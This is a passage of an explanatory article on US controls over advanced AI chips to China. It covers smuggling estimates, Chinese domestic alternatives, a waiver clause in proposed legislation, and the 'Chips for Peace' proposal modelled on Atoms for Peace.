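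Nvidia argued in October that diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. This is hard to reconcile with the smuggling estimate. If China has about a million H100 equivalents of its own chips, 450,000 smuggled ones would add substantially to its supply. But both figures are imprecise, and nobody has counted the smuggled chips.

### Other suppliers

Chinese commentators propose buying Chinese chips instead. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* expect tighter controls to speed up the move to processors from Huawei and Cambricon. They concede that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

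American leverage over chips is closer to what it was over enriched uranium in the 1960s than in the late 1970s, when customers had other suppliers. The ChinaTalk hosts put the American stock of computing power at more than thirty million H100 equivalents. Brown thinks China could approach parity in chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing lithography machines at the present rate. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary waive the requirements if foreign chips without them became common enough to put American companies at an undue disadvantage. A buyer that disliked inspection could therefore hope to avoid it by waiting for a waiver.

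"Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal in Lawfare, calls for the United States and its allies to regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and coordinate controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. The name and the central exchange come from Atoms for Peace, in which recipients accepted limits in return for technology. The proposal leaves much of the verification to be worked out, and its success depends on how many suppliers join. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking tools and would have to agree. If China had competitive chips of its own, it would have little reason to hold its customers to the same terms.
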